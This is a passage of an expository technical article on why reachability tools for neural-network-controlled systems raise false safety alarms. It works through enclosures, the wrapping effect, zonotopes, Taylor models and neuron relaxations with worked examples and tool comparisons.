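# False alarms in reachability analysis of systems controlled by neural networks

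## What a reachability tool computes and when it raises a flag

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a physical system under automatic control cannot enter a dangerous state. A reachability tool takes a mathematical model of the system, a set of possible starting states and a time limit, and computes a region that contains every state the system could occupy within that limit. If the region contains no dangerous states, the system is safe within the time limit, whichever of the starting states it begins in. Control engineers have worked on these methods for decades, and since the late 2010s researchers have extended them to systems in which a neural network is the controller.

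The computed region is usually larger than the set of states the system actually visits. When the region overlaps the dangerous states, the tool cannot verify that the system is safe, so it raises a flag. Sometimes a real run of the system does reach a dangerous state. In other cases, the overlap contains only states that no real run visits, and the flag is a false alarm, or spurious flag.

### The closed loop

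Control engineers call the physical system that a controller steers the plant. It may be a car, an aircraft or a pendulum. Its state $s$ is a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and angles, and a differential equation gives the rate at which the state changes under a command $u$:

$$\dot{s}(t) = f(s(t), u(t)).$$

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the controller runs once every $T$ seconds. Each time, it reads the state, computes a command, and holds that command constant until the next one. The interval between two runs is a control step. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the command affects the state and the state determines the next command. As long as $f$ does not change too steeply with the state, each starting state has exactly one trajectory, so we can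 ask whether any given starting state leads to danger.

Holding the command constant between controller updates affects the answer. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual friendly competition among reachability tools for neural controllers. Three tools proved that one benchmark, a pendulum whose controller runs every 0.05 seconds, meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously. In that version, a simulation from a corner of the initial set misses the required range of angles.

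The controllers are feedforward networks of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result $z$. The most common activation function is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1 along a similar S-shaped curve. Clavière and colleagues give a small ReLU example with inputs 1 and 2. One hidden neuron computes $-1\cdot 1+4\cdot 2+5=12$ and outputs 12. The other computes $3\cdot 1-8\cdot 2+6=-7$ and outputs 0. The output neuron, which has no ReLU, returns $-0.5\cdot 12+1\cdot 0+2=-4$. The weights are fixed during the analysis because training is already finished.

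### A car that must keep its distance

The adaptive cruise control benchmark in the competition gives a concrete picture. Two cars drive in the same lane, and a network controls the acceleration of the rear one (the "ego" car). For each car the position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ obey

$$\dot{x}=v,\qquad \dot{v}=a,\qquad \dot{a}=-2a+2a_c-0.0001\,v^2,$$

where $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. The lead car suddenly brakes, with $a_c=-2$. The network, which has five layers of 20 neurons, receives the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. The horizon is 5 seconds, so the controller runs 50 times.

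The safe distance grows with speed: $D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}$. The unsafe set therefore contains every state with

$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} < 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}.$$

The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the ego car starts between 10 and 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Both accelerations start at zero. The cars therefore start 79 to 100 metres apart. The safe distance is about 52 metres, so the margin is at least 26 metres. The question is whether any of the infinitely many combinations of these starting values lets the margin shrink to zero within 5 seconds.

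### Reachable sets and enclosures

Write $X_0$ for the initial set and $F$ for the effect of one control step of the closed loop. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the reachable set by recursion:

$$R_0 = X_0,\qquad R_{k+1} = F(R_k),$$

where $F(R_k)$ collects the successors of all the states in $R_k$. For a plant that moves continuously the tool must also cover the time between control instants, since a car can be too close at 0.15 seconds and clear again at 0.2. Clavière and colleagues fault an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for checking only a set of discrete instants. The closed loop is safe if the reachable set over the whole horizon has no state in common with the unsafe set $U$.

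Computing $R_k$ exactly is rarely possible, so the tool computes an over-approximation, or enclosure: a set $\bar{R}_k$ that certainly contains $R_k$ and may contain more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the scheme that most tools share. At each control step the tool

1. bounds the commands that the network could issue for any state in the current enclosure;
2. bounds every path the plant could follow for one control step under any of those commands;
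3. takes an enclosure of the states at the end of the step as the starting set for the next step.

In the cruise control benchmark, the tool repeats this cycle 50 times. Clavière and colleagues prove by induction that a procedure of this kind is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe system. The initial enclosure contains $X_0$. If the enclosure at step $k$ contains every state reachable at that step, and the bounds on the network and plant cover all their possible behavior, then the same holds for the enclosure at step $k+1$.

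A set of states is infinite, so the tool stores it as a shape that a short list of numbers can specify. A box gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. A polytope is a region bounded by flat faces, each defined by a linear inequality. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments. It is a symmetric polytope, and applying a linear map to it gives another zonotope. A Taylor model is a polynomial, typically in the initial state and time, together with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

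If $\bar{R}\cap U=\emptyset$, the system is safe, because soundness guarantees $R\subseteq\bar{R}$ and so the true reachable set $R$ also misses $U$. If $\bar{R}\cap U$ contains a state $p$, then either $p$ belongs to $R$ and a real trajectory reaches it, or $p$ belongs only to the surplus $\bar{R}\setminus R$. A non-empty intersection therefore does not show whether the system is safe.

An example with one state variable shows how the surplus arises. Let the next state be $x+u$ and let the controller issue $u=-x/2$, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. The state halves, so from the initial set $[-1,1]$ the true set after one step is $[-0.5,0.5]$. A crude tool computes that $u$ lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$ and then allows any such command at any state, which gives $[-1.5,1.5]$. If the unsafe set is $x\ge 1.2$, the tool raises a false flag. Everett and colleagues criticise this shortcut because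 a controller does not apply both of its extreme commands at every state. The looseness causes a false flag only if the enclosure reaches the unsafe set, so if the unsafe set were $x\ge 2$, the same enclosure would prove the step safe.

Simulation has the opposite limitation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe falsification as the search for an input under which a system violates its specification. A successful search proves that the system is unsafe, but after a failed one, starting states that the search did not try could still lead to a violation. When a reachability tool raises a flag, the analyst therefore has no proof of safety from the enclosure, and no proof of danger unless a simulated run violates the specification.

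### Why tools do not compute the exact set

A tool that computed $R$ exactly would raise no false alarms. Theoretical results limit exact computation, but they concern different parts of the loop, and some do not apply when time is bounded.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this for a plant that only copies the command into the state. The proof uses a ReLU network that executes one instruction of a two-counter machine on each pass round the loop. A two-counter machine is a simple model of a computer whose memory is a program line number and two counters. An algorithm that could decide whether the loop ever reaches the "stop" line could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is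 impossible. The proof needs only six hidden layers, three inputs and a single starting state.

A fixed horizon removes that obstacle. Schilling and Zimmermann note that a ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat faces, possibly unbounded) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, as a linear plant does in discrete time, an algorithm can compute the exact reachable set step by step, though the number of polyhedra may multiply at every step.

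Nonlinear plants are harder. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) covers differential equations whose solution at time $T$ encodes the memory of a computer after $T$ steps, so deciding whether such a plant ever reaches a given state can amount to solving the halting problem. According to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012), reachability is undecidable even within a time limit for hybrid automata, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, if variables can decrease or a switching condition can compare two variables. Clavière and colleagues treat bounded-time safety with a nonlinear plant as undecidable for any type of controller. These theorems rule out an exact method that works for every plant, but they don't show that safety is undecidable for a car that receives 50 commands at known instants, which is much simpler than a general hybrid automaton.

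The network is also hard to check. Guy Katz and colleagues had claimed that checking a ReLU network against linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU function, which makes each neuron either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Fixing the status of every neuron makes the network linear and the check easy, but the cruise controller's 100 neurons allow $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Many of these can never occur, and exact solvers can rule them out, but the solvers still become slow on large networks. A closed loop is harder still,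 because 50 control steps are equivalent to 50 copies of the network in a row.

For sigmoid and tanh networks, it is not even known whether verification is decidable in general. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that it is decidable exactly when the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is, and whether that theory is decidable is an open problem. *Verisig* (2018) had already shown that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, and for deeper ones if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

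An algorithm can avoid undecidability by allowing some false alarms. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives one that always terminates, answering either that the system is safe or that a version of it perturbed by a chosen tolerance $\delta$ reaches a slightly enlarged unsafe set. A system that passes close to the unsafe set without entering it may get the second answer, which is a false alarm. The user controls how close by choosing $\delta$, though the computation needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

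### Three verdicts, and three kinds of "unknown"

In the competition, each tool returns one of three verdicts on a benchmark. "Verified" means the enclosure satisfies the specification. "Falsified" means the tool has found a run that violates it. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the specification, CORA encloses that run rigorously, because ordinary simulation has numerical error. "Unknown" means the tool has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

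An "unknown" result covers outcomes that call for different responses. In one, the enclosure touches the unsafe set. Strictly speaking, only this outcome is a flag, and it gives the analyst a time and a region of the state space in which to look for a real violation.

The enclosure may also grow far too large. On a spacecraft docking benchmark with a 40-second horizon, Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's simulated runs look stable while its reachable set "explodes over time". An enclosure that large overlaps almost any unsafe set, so the overlap doesn't help locate a real violation.

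Many specifications also require the system to reach a goal, which means the final enclosure must fit inside a goal set. In a benchmark with a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, the altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06. The tool JuliaReach could not prove this from the full initial set, in which positions and velocities range over ±0.4, but it succeeded when the range was reduced to ±0.004. Its simulations suggested that the controller was correct for the full set, and two other tools proved it. The published tables print the same question mark for all of these outcomes, so the number of question marks does not give the number of flags.

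### Where the surplus comes from

Four mechanisms inflate the enclosure. First, the stored shape seldom fits the set it has to contain, and repeated enclosure compounds the misfit, which is known as the wrapping effect. Second, the tool replaces each neuron's activation function with simpler bounds, and this relaxation admits outputs that the neuron never produces. Third, the excess carries over from one control step to the next, because a larger set of states yields a larger set of commands, and it grows further if the tool does not track which command belongs to which state. Fourth, some controllers choose from a short list of commands instead of computing a number. When the enclosure straddles the boundary between two choices, the tool has to follow both, even if every real trajectory at that moment receives the same command.

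## Growth from enclosing sets in simple shapes

Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic in the 1960s to compute with guaranteed error bounds. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and every operation returns limits that contain all possible results. With several state variables, the limits form a box. Moore noticed that the boxes can grow very large while the sets inside them do not, and researchers now call this growth the wrapping effect.

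Wrapping occurs only with two or more state variables, because an interval can exactly represent any connected set of values of a single variable. The false alarm in the one-variable loop with the command $u=-x/2$ came from ignoring the link between state and command. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) calls this the dependency problem and treats it as a separate source of overestimation.

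### A rotating square

Moore's classic example, in the version that *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses, is the system

$$\dot x = y,\qquad \dot y=-x,$$

started from the square $[0.95,1.05]\times[-0.05,0.05]$. Every trajectory circles the origin at one radian per unit of time, so the square turns rigidly and keeps its size. Suppose a tool computes the square after a turn through an angle $\theta$ and stores the result as an upright box. If the half-width was $h$, the corner furthest to the right now lies $h(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|)$ from the centre. The box is therefore wider than the original square by the factor

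$$|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|.$$

If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that encloses it is 1.414 times as wide as the square. In the next step, this larger box is rotated and enclosed in turn, so the width grows by the same factor again. After ten steps the box is $1.414^{10} \approx 32$ times as wide as the square inside it.

If the system also shrinks every distance by a factor of 0.9 per step, all trajectories spiral into the origin. After ten steps, the true set has shrunk to $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ of its original size. The boxed set grows by a factor of $0.9\cdot1.414\approx1.27$ per step, so after ten steps it is about 11 times as wide as at the start. The analysis can therefore raise a false alarm for a stable system even when the calculation involves no neural network, nonlinearity or rounding error.

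Shorter steps make the box grow more, even though they make ordinary simulation more accurate. A full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees inflates the box 16-fold, and one in 100 steps inflates it about 370-fold. As the steps shrink, the factor approaches $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535.

Some recent methods still use boxes because they take little computation. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) bound a whole closed loop by simulating one trajectory of a system with twice as many variables, a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. For Moore's rotation, the widths $w_x$ and $w_y$ in such a system obey $\dot w_x=w_y$ and $\dot w_y=w_x$, so both grow as $e^t$. At time 4 the centre of the box is at $x=-0.65$, but the half-width is 2.73, so the right edge reaches 2.08. An unsafe set $x\ge 2$ then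 causes a false alarm, although no trajectory ever passes $x=1.06$. Jafarpour and colleagues tighten their boxes by splitting the initial set, which makes each piece start smaller but doesn't change this growth rate.

### Axes that follow the set

Rudolf Lohner's remedy, from the 1980s, is to store a box in axes that turn with the set. The set is then all points $c+Br$, where $c$ is the centre, the columns of $B$ are the axes, and $r$ ranges over the box. A linear step with matrix $A$ maps these to the points $Ac+ABr$. The tool can represent this image exactly by keeping the same box for $r$ and storing $Ac$ as the new centre and $AB$ as the new axes. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* calls this the parallelepiped method.

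The trouble comes from the small errors that each step adds. The tool has to express them in the current axes, which means multiplying by $B^{-1}$. Over many steps the columns of $B$ tend to line up with the direction in which the system stretches most. $B$ then comes close to having no inverse, and the entries of $B^{-1}$ become huge. Lohner's method avoids this by factoring the new axes at each step:

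$$AB=QR.$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length one, and $R$ is triangular. The tool keeps $Q$ as the new axes and encloses the points $Rr$ in a new box. Perpendicular axes are never nearly parallel, so a small error stays small when expressed in them. For the contracting rotation, $Q$ is the 45-degree turn and $R$ is 0.9 times the identity matrix, so the box shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step with no surplus. Reporting the result as an upright box widens it by a factor of at most 1.414, and only at the end.

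The method leaks when $R$ has entries off its diagonal, because $Rr$ is then a sheared box and the tool encloses it in a straight one. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives a bound by Nedialkov and Jackson for a system that applies the same matrix $A$ at every step. After $n$ steps, the part of the width that comes from the initial set is at most

$$\operatorname{cond}(P)\,\rho(A)^n\,w(x_0).$$

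Here $w(x_0)$ is the initial width, and $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude, which sets the true long-run growth rate. The number $\operatorname{cond}(P)$ measures how close the eigenvectors of $A$ are to being parallel. It is 1 for the contracting rotation and about 20 for the matrix with rows $(0.9,\,1)$ and $(0,\,0.8)$, whose two eigenvectors are less than 6 degrees apart. Part of that factor reflects real growth, because such a matrix stretches a set for several steps before shrinking it. The rest is possible overestimation, but it doesn't compound with each step as the overestimation from boxes does.

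Tools can reduce boxing further by separating the initial uncertainty from new errors. *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) does this with the form $x_0+C\,r+E$, where the matrix $C$ carries the initial uncertainty forward and $E$ collects the errors.

Enclosures grow more when the plant is nonlinear, because the matrix $A$ then consists of derivatives that vary over the enclosure and the tool has to multiply by a range of matrices. *Lagrangian Reachabililty* (2017) identifies these products as a source of large over-approximations when the ranges are wide. Its method encloses the reachable set in ellipses and includes a step that boxes them, where the orientation of the box affects its area. For an ellipse from one of its experiments, the upright box has 1.76 times the area of the rectangle aligned with the ellipse. *A Novel Approach to the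 Initial Value Problem* (2025) reports that specialists regard Lohner's method as the best remedy for wrapping, though nobody has studied its complexity and numerical behaviour in general.

### Zonotopes and the cost of dropping generators

A zonotope avoids the choice of axes by allowing any number of them. It is the set of points

$$c+\alpha_1g_1+\dots+\alpha_mg_m,\qquad -1\le\alpha_i\le 1,$$

where the vectors $g_i$ are its generators. A linear map sends each $g_i$ to $Ag_i$, and the result is exactly the image of the set. Moore's square has two generators, which simply rotate, so the square keeps its size forever.

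However, the number of generators grows with every new error and every neuron whose activation function the tool replaces with bounds. A tool that added one generator for each of the cruise controller's 100 neurons would have more than 5,000 after 50 control steps, for a system with six state variables. To keep the calculation manageable, the tool reduces the order of the zonotope, usually by keeping the longest generators and replacing the others with an upright box. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced generators' entries in that coordinate. Boxing the generators $(0.7,0.7)$ and $(0.7,-0.7)$ gives a half-width of 1.4 in both directions, which is Moore's factor again. Order reduction therefore brings back wrapping, but only for the part of the set that the tool boxes.

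The growth from reduction can be small. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested reduction on networks that classify points in a plane. Each layer of 200 tanh neurons created about 200 new generators. Cutting them to 128 reduced the area that the method could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points. Xie and Alanwar also tried rotating the axes before enclosing the discarded generators in a box, much as Lohner does. This never helped, and on an overtrained network it reduced the certified area by up to 14 points. Each discarded generator began as the error of a single neuron and lay along a coordinate axis, so a box aligned with the axes already fit exactly. The networks did not control a plant, so the test did not measure how reduction losses build up over many control steps.

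Other variants keep more detail but need more computation. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the $\alpha_i$ must satisfy, which lets it represent any bounded polytope, including asymmetric ones. Zhang and Xu (2022) use this shape in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* to compute the exact reachable set for linear plants, along with over-approximations that are faster to compute.

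### Taylor models and their remainders

For Moore's rotation, the polynomial in a Taylor model gives the position each starting point moves to, so the square itself doesn't wrap. The error interval, or remainder, still wraps because, as Wang and colleagues point out, ordinary Taylor model arithmetic computes remainders with intervals and therefore encloses them in a box after every linear map.

Suppose each step of the contracting 45-degree rotation adds a new error of ±0.001 in each coordinate. A tool that boxes the accumulated remainder at every step multiplies it by 1.27 each time, and after 50 steps it has grown to about ±634. Almost all of this is wrapping. The alternative is to store each error box $I_j$ together with the matrices that have acted on it since,

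$$I_{50}+A\,I_{49}+A^2I_{48}+\dots+A^{49}I_1,$$

and to evaluate the sum only once, at the end. That gives ±0.012. Tools call these stored terms symbolic remainders. Flow\*, a Taylor model tool for plants, uses them across time steps, and POLAR-Express, the tool of Wang and colleagues, uses them across the layers of the network, where the weights play the part of $A$. Bounding several control steps at once, as Rober and How (2024) do in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, removes intermediate enclosures in a similar way.

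In POLAR-Express, the time taken by symbolic remainders grows with the square of the number of layers, while the time for plain propagation grows linearly. Symbolic remainders also cover only the linear part of each layer. The tool evaluates the nonlinear terms with intervals and encloses all the stored errors in a single box at the network's output, so some wrapping remains at every control step.

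Preconditioning applies Lohner's idea to Taylor models. It splits the model into an inner model, which maps the initial states to a normalised box, and an outer model, which maps that box to the current set using axes that follow the set. The remainder then grows in those axes. Flow\* offers this for plants, and Verisig 2.0 uses it for loops with sigmoid and tanh controllers. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express produced almost the same enclosures on systems with few state variables. On larger systems, Verisig 2.0 either produced much looser sets than POLAR-Express or completed fewer steps. On a 12-variable quadrotor, it failed during the first control step after about five hours.

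A more accurate polynomial can leave a larger remainder. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, one with an error interval about half as wide as the other's. When the input is itself a Taylor model with a remainder of ±0.1, the more accurate cubic gives an output remainder of about ±0.047 and the less accurate one ±0.025. The more accurate cubic has larger coefficients, which amplify the input's error. POLAR-Express therefore computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each activation function and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder when combined with the input's Taylor model.

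### Curved sets

Zonotopes are convex, so they fit curved sets badly. For example, the points $(\alpha,\alpha^2)$ for $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 form an arc with no area, but any convex shape that contains the arc has an area of at least 4/3. The polynomial zonotopes in CORA allow products and powers of the $\alpha_i$, so they can represent this arc exactly, with one symbol and two generators. Polynomial maps of polynomial zonotopes are also exact, until the number of terms has to be reduced.

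Sigmoid and tanh neurons take the set out of this class. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope, of any degree, equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. Tools therefore replace the sigmoid with a polynomial and add an error bound. Most use a Taylor polynomial, which is accurate near the centre of the enclosure but can be very inaccurate at its edges. The sigmoid's formula divides by zero at the complex inputs $\pm i\pi$, so for an enclosure centred on zero the Taylor series converges only up to a distance of $\pi$. Beyond that, a higher degree makes the error worse. On the interval $[-4,4]$, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is wrong by up to 3.46, while the sigmoid itself stays between 0 and 1.

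Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which spread their accuracy over the whole interval. At the same degree and on the same interval, the error is 0.00044. They ran both versions through the same pipeline, so that only the polynomial differed. In one test, an oscillator whose damping varies with its position had to keep both state variables within ±3.2 for 100 steps and finish with both within ±0.5. From a wide initial set, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 and the verdict was "unknown". The Chebyshev version proved the specification, so the "unknown" came from the looseness of the Taylor enclosure.

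The Chebyshev version's advantage over the Taylor version depends on how wide the sets are. On published benchmark instances, including the cruise controller, their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. The two versions differed when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial set of TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. At 82 times the published width, the Taylor version failed, while the Chebyshev version finished with an enclosure about eight times as wide as the simulated set. In most of the other closed loops, the largest initial set that the Chebyshev version could handle was only 2 to 22 percent wider than the Taylor version's. These results cover only the states at the end of each step.

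Wrapping limited both versions. In a family of oscillators with sigmoid damping, the simulated states shrank to a point, but both enclosures exploded once the box carried from step to step reached a width of about 1. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to re-boxing at every step, and leave replacing it with Lohner's QR method to future work.

### Changing shape between the plant and the network

Many tools use one shape for the plant and another for the network, because the best methods for each developed separately. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. At each control instant, it encloses the plant's Taylor model in a zonotope, passes the zonotope through the network, and converts the result back to a Taylor model. Each time, the conversion can lose the curvature of the set, as with the arc, and some of the information about which starting state led to which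 current state.

In the loop $x+u$ with $u=-x/2$, the width of the computed next set depends on whether the state and the command share a symbol. If the tool writes the state as $\alpha_1$ and the command as $-\alpha_1/2$, their sum is $\alpha_1/2$, which is the exact next set. If the conversion gives the command a new symbol, the sum is $\alpha_1-\alpha_2/2$, which is the crude enclosure and three times as wide. For this reason, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) keeps the same symbols through the plant and the network.

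*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) encloses the plant's Taylor model in a box and fits a polynomial to the network over that box. It preserves much of the link between state and command because it then evaluates the polynomial on the original Taylor model. However, the fit has to hold for states outside the Taylor model, which can enlarge its error bound.

Wang and colleagues ran several tools on 29 combinations of plant and controller. The table counts how often each tool proved or disproved the specification. The last row pairs α,β-CROWN, a network verifier, with Flow\*, which receives only an interval of commands from it.

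| Tool | Shape | Decided | Unknown | Crashed or not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Taylor model | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | polynomial zonotope | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| JuliaReach | zonotope and Taylor model | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor model | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | interval and Taylor model | 2 | 27 | 0 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that conversion matters, since α,β-CROWN bounds networks tightly and Flow\* is a precise tool for plants. The other rows compare whole tools, which also differ in how they bound the network, and POLAR-Express's developers chose the settings. Most specifications require the system to reach a target, so an "unknown" here is usually a sign of looseness and not a flag in the strict sense. CORA's count should also be read with caution, because its sets and simulated runs disagreed with those of the other tools on one plant,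 and its enclosure on the quadrotor did not contain the simulated runs and so was not an over-approximation.

The precision lost in conversion does not always decide whether a proof succeeds. JuliaReach proved a spacecraft docking benchmark in 37 seconds and an attitude control benchmark in 20 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which avoids conversion by keeping Taylor models throughout, returned "unknown" on both, after 55 and 21 minutes respectively. On the quadrotor, however, JuliaReach's enclosure exploded after 25 control steps, while POLAR-Express completed the proof.

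## Loose bounds on the neural network

Better shapes would not remove all of the surplus, because the tool also has to bound the network's output at every control step. Relaxing each neuron adds false outputs, and later layers combine them into commands that the controller never issues. The tool then computes where the plant could go under those commands too.

### Straight lines around a ReLU neuron

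Suppose the tool has computed that a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. (In this subsection, $u$ is an upper limit, not a command.) If $l\ge 0$, the neuron returns $z$, and if $u\le 0$, it returns 0. In both cases the function is linear over the whole interval, so the tool can represent it exactly and the neuron adds no error.

If $l<0<u$, the bend lies inside the interval. The ReLU curves upward, so the straight line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$ never falls below it:

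$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, since $\alpha z\le z$ when $z$ is positive and $\alpha z\le 0$ when it is negative. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states that the verifier α,β-CROWN uses these bounds.

The gap between the upper line and the ReLU widens from $l$ up to 0, because the line rises while the ReLU stays at zero. Beyond 0 the gap narrows, because the ReLU rises more steeply than the line. It is therefore largest at $z=0$, where it equals

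$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

On $[-1,1]$ the largest gap is 0.5. A neuron with input 0 returns 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 0.5. On the equally wide interval $[-0.1,1.9]$, the largest gap is only 0.095. For a given width, the gap is worst when the interval is centred on zero, and it then equals a quarter of the width. Wide sets loosen the bounds because more neurons have input intervals that contain zero and the gap at each of these neurons is larger.

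The slope of the lower line also affects how loose the bounds are. On $[-0.1,1.9]$, a lower line with slope 1 is at most 0.1 below the ReLU, while one with slope 0 is up to 1.9 below it. A simple rule is to use slope 1 if $u>-l$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the upper and lower lines.

In a zonotope, the lines bounding a neuron's output must be parallel, because the zonotope stores the output as a linear function plus a symmetric error term. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) gives both lines the slope $u/(u-l)$, so the vertical distance between them is $-ul/(u-l)$ everywhere. On $[-1,1]$, the neuron's output is enclosed by $z/2+1/4\pm1/4$.

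### Sigmoid and tanh neurons

Sigmoid and tanh curves have no straight pieces, so every such neuron adds some error. Koller and colleagues take the line through the origin with slope

$$m=\frac{\phi(u)-\phi(l)}{u-l},$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, and look for the largest distances between curve and line in each direction. These can occur only at the ends of the interval or where the curve has slope $m$. For tanh, the latter points are $z=\pm\tanh^{-1}\sqrt{1-m}$, so the tool needs to check at most four points and does not have to sample the curve.

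On $[-1,1]$, the line joining the endpoints of tanh has slope 0.76 and stays within 0.08 of the function. On $[-4,4]$, the slope is 0.25 and the error reaches 0.54, because a single line cannot closely fit both the steep middle and the flat ends.

The choice of line can determine whether the analysis raises a false alarm. An earlier zonotope method by Singh and colleagues, which JuliaReach uses, takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. For tanh on $[-1,1]$, that slope is 0.42 and the error is 0.34, four times the error of the line Koller and colleagues use. Koller and colleagues prove that the band from their line is never larger than Singh's, and show a network whose computed output set touches the unsafe region under Singh's bounds but not under theirs. The network and its inputs are the same in both cases, so the alarm is false and comes entirely from Singh's looser bounds.

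The upper and lower lines can fit more closely if they need not be parallel. For positive inputs tanh curves downward, so the chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it. The reverse holds for negative inputs. If the interval contains zero, the tool usually uses one tangent above the curve and one below. Li and colleagues describe this construction for the sine function, which curves in the same way between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

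### A controller with two neurons

From here on $u$ is the command again. Take the controller

$$u=-\big(\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)\big),$$

which has two ReLU neurons and always equals $-x$. Let the state $x$ lie in $[-r,r]$ and let the next state be $x+u$. Every trajectory then lands exactly on 0 after one step.

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output to $[0,r]$, so the command lies in $[-r,r]$. This range is exact, but it doesn't record which command belongs to which state, so the tool computes that $x+u$ lies in $[-2r,2r]$.

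Now use lines. Each neuron's input covers $[-r,r]$, so the upper lines are $(x+r)/2$ for the first neuron and $(r-x)/2$ for the second. If both lower lines have slope 0, the difference between the two outputs lies between $(x-r)/2$ and $(x+r)/2$, and

$$u=-\frac{x}{2}\pm\frac{r}{2}.$$

Half of the link to the state survives, and $x+u$ lies in $[-r,r]$. If both lower lines have slope $1/2$ in the neuron's own input, the bounds become

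$$u=-x\pm\frac{r}{2},$$

and $x+u$ lies in $[-r/2,r/2]$. With $r=1$ and an unsafe set $x\ge0.8$, the interval bound and the slope-0 bound both raise a false alarm, and the slope-1/2 bound proves the step safe.

However, the best lower line depends on which quantity the tool is bounding. The slope-1/2 bound admits commands up to $1.5r$, whereas the other two admit commands only up to $r$. If the specification limited the size of the command to $1.2r$, only the slope-1/2 bound would raise a false alarm.

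The remaining error of $r/2$ comes from bounding the neurons one at a time. At $x=0$ both neurons return 0, but the relaxation allows one to return $r/2$ while the other returns 0, and no state produces that pair. Choosing better lower slopes cannot remove this error. Using the lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 together gives the smallest convex region around each ReLU, but it doesn't help either, because it still allows the pair $(r/2,0)$ at $x=0$.

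Splitting the interval at 0 removes the error. On $[0,r]$ the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, and on $[-r,0]$ it is the other way round. Both neurons are therefore linear on each half, so the tool computes $u=-x$ exactly. Without the split, the surplus becomes part of the starting set for the next control step, where it affects the bounds on the network again.

### What each method keeps of the link

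Interval propagation passes a lower and an upper limit from layer to layer. It is fast and keeps only the range of each neuron.

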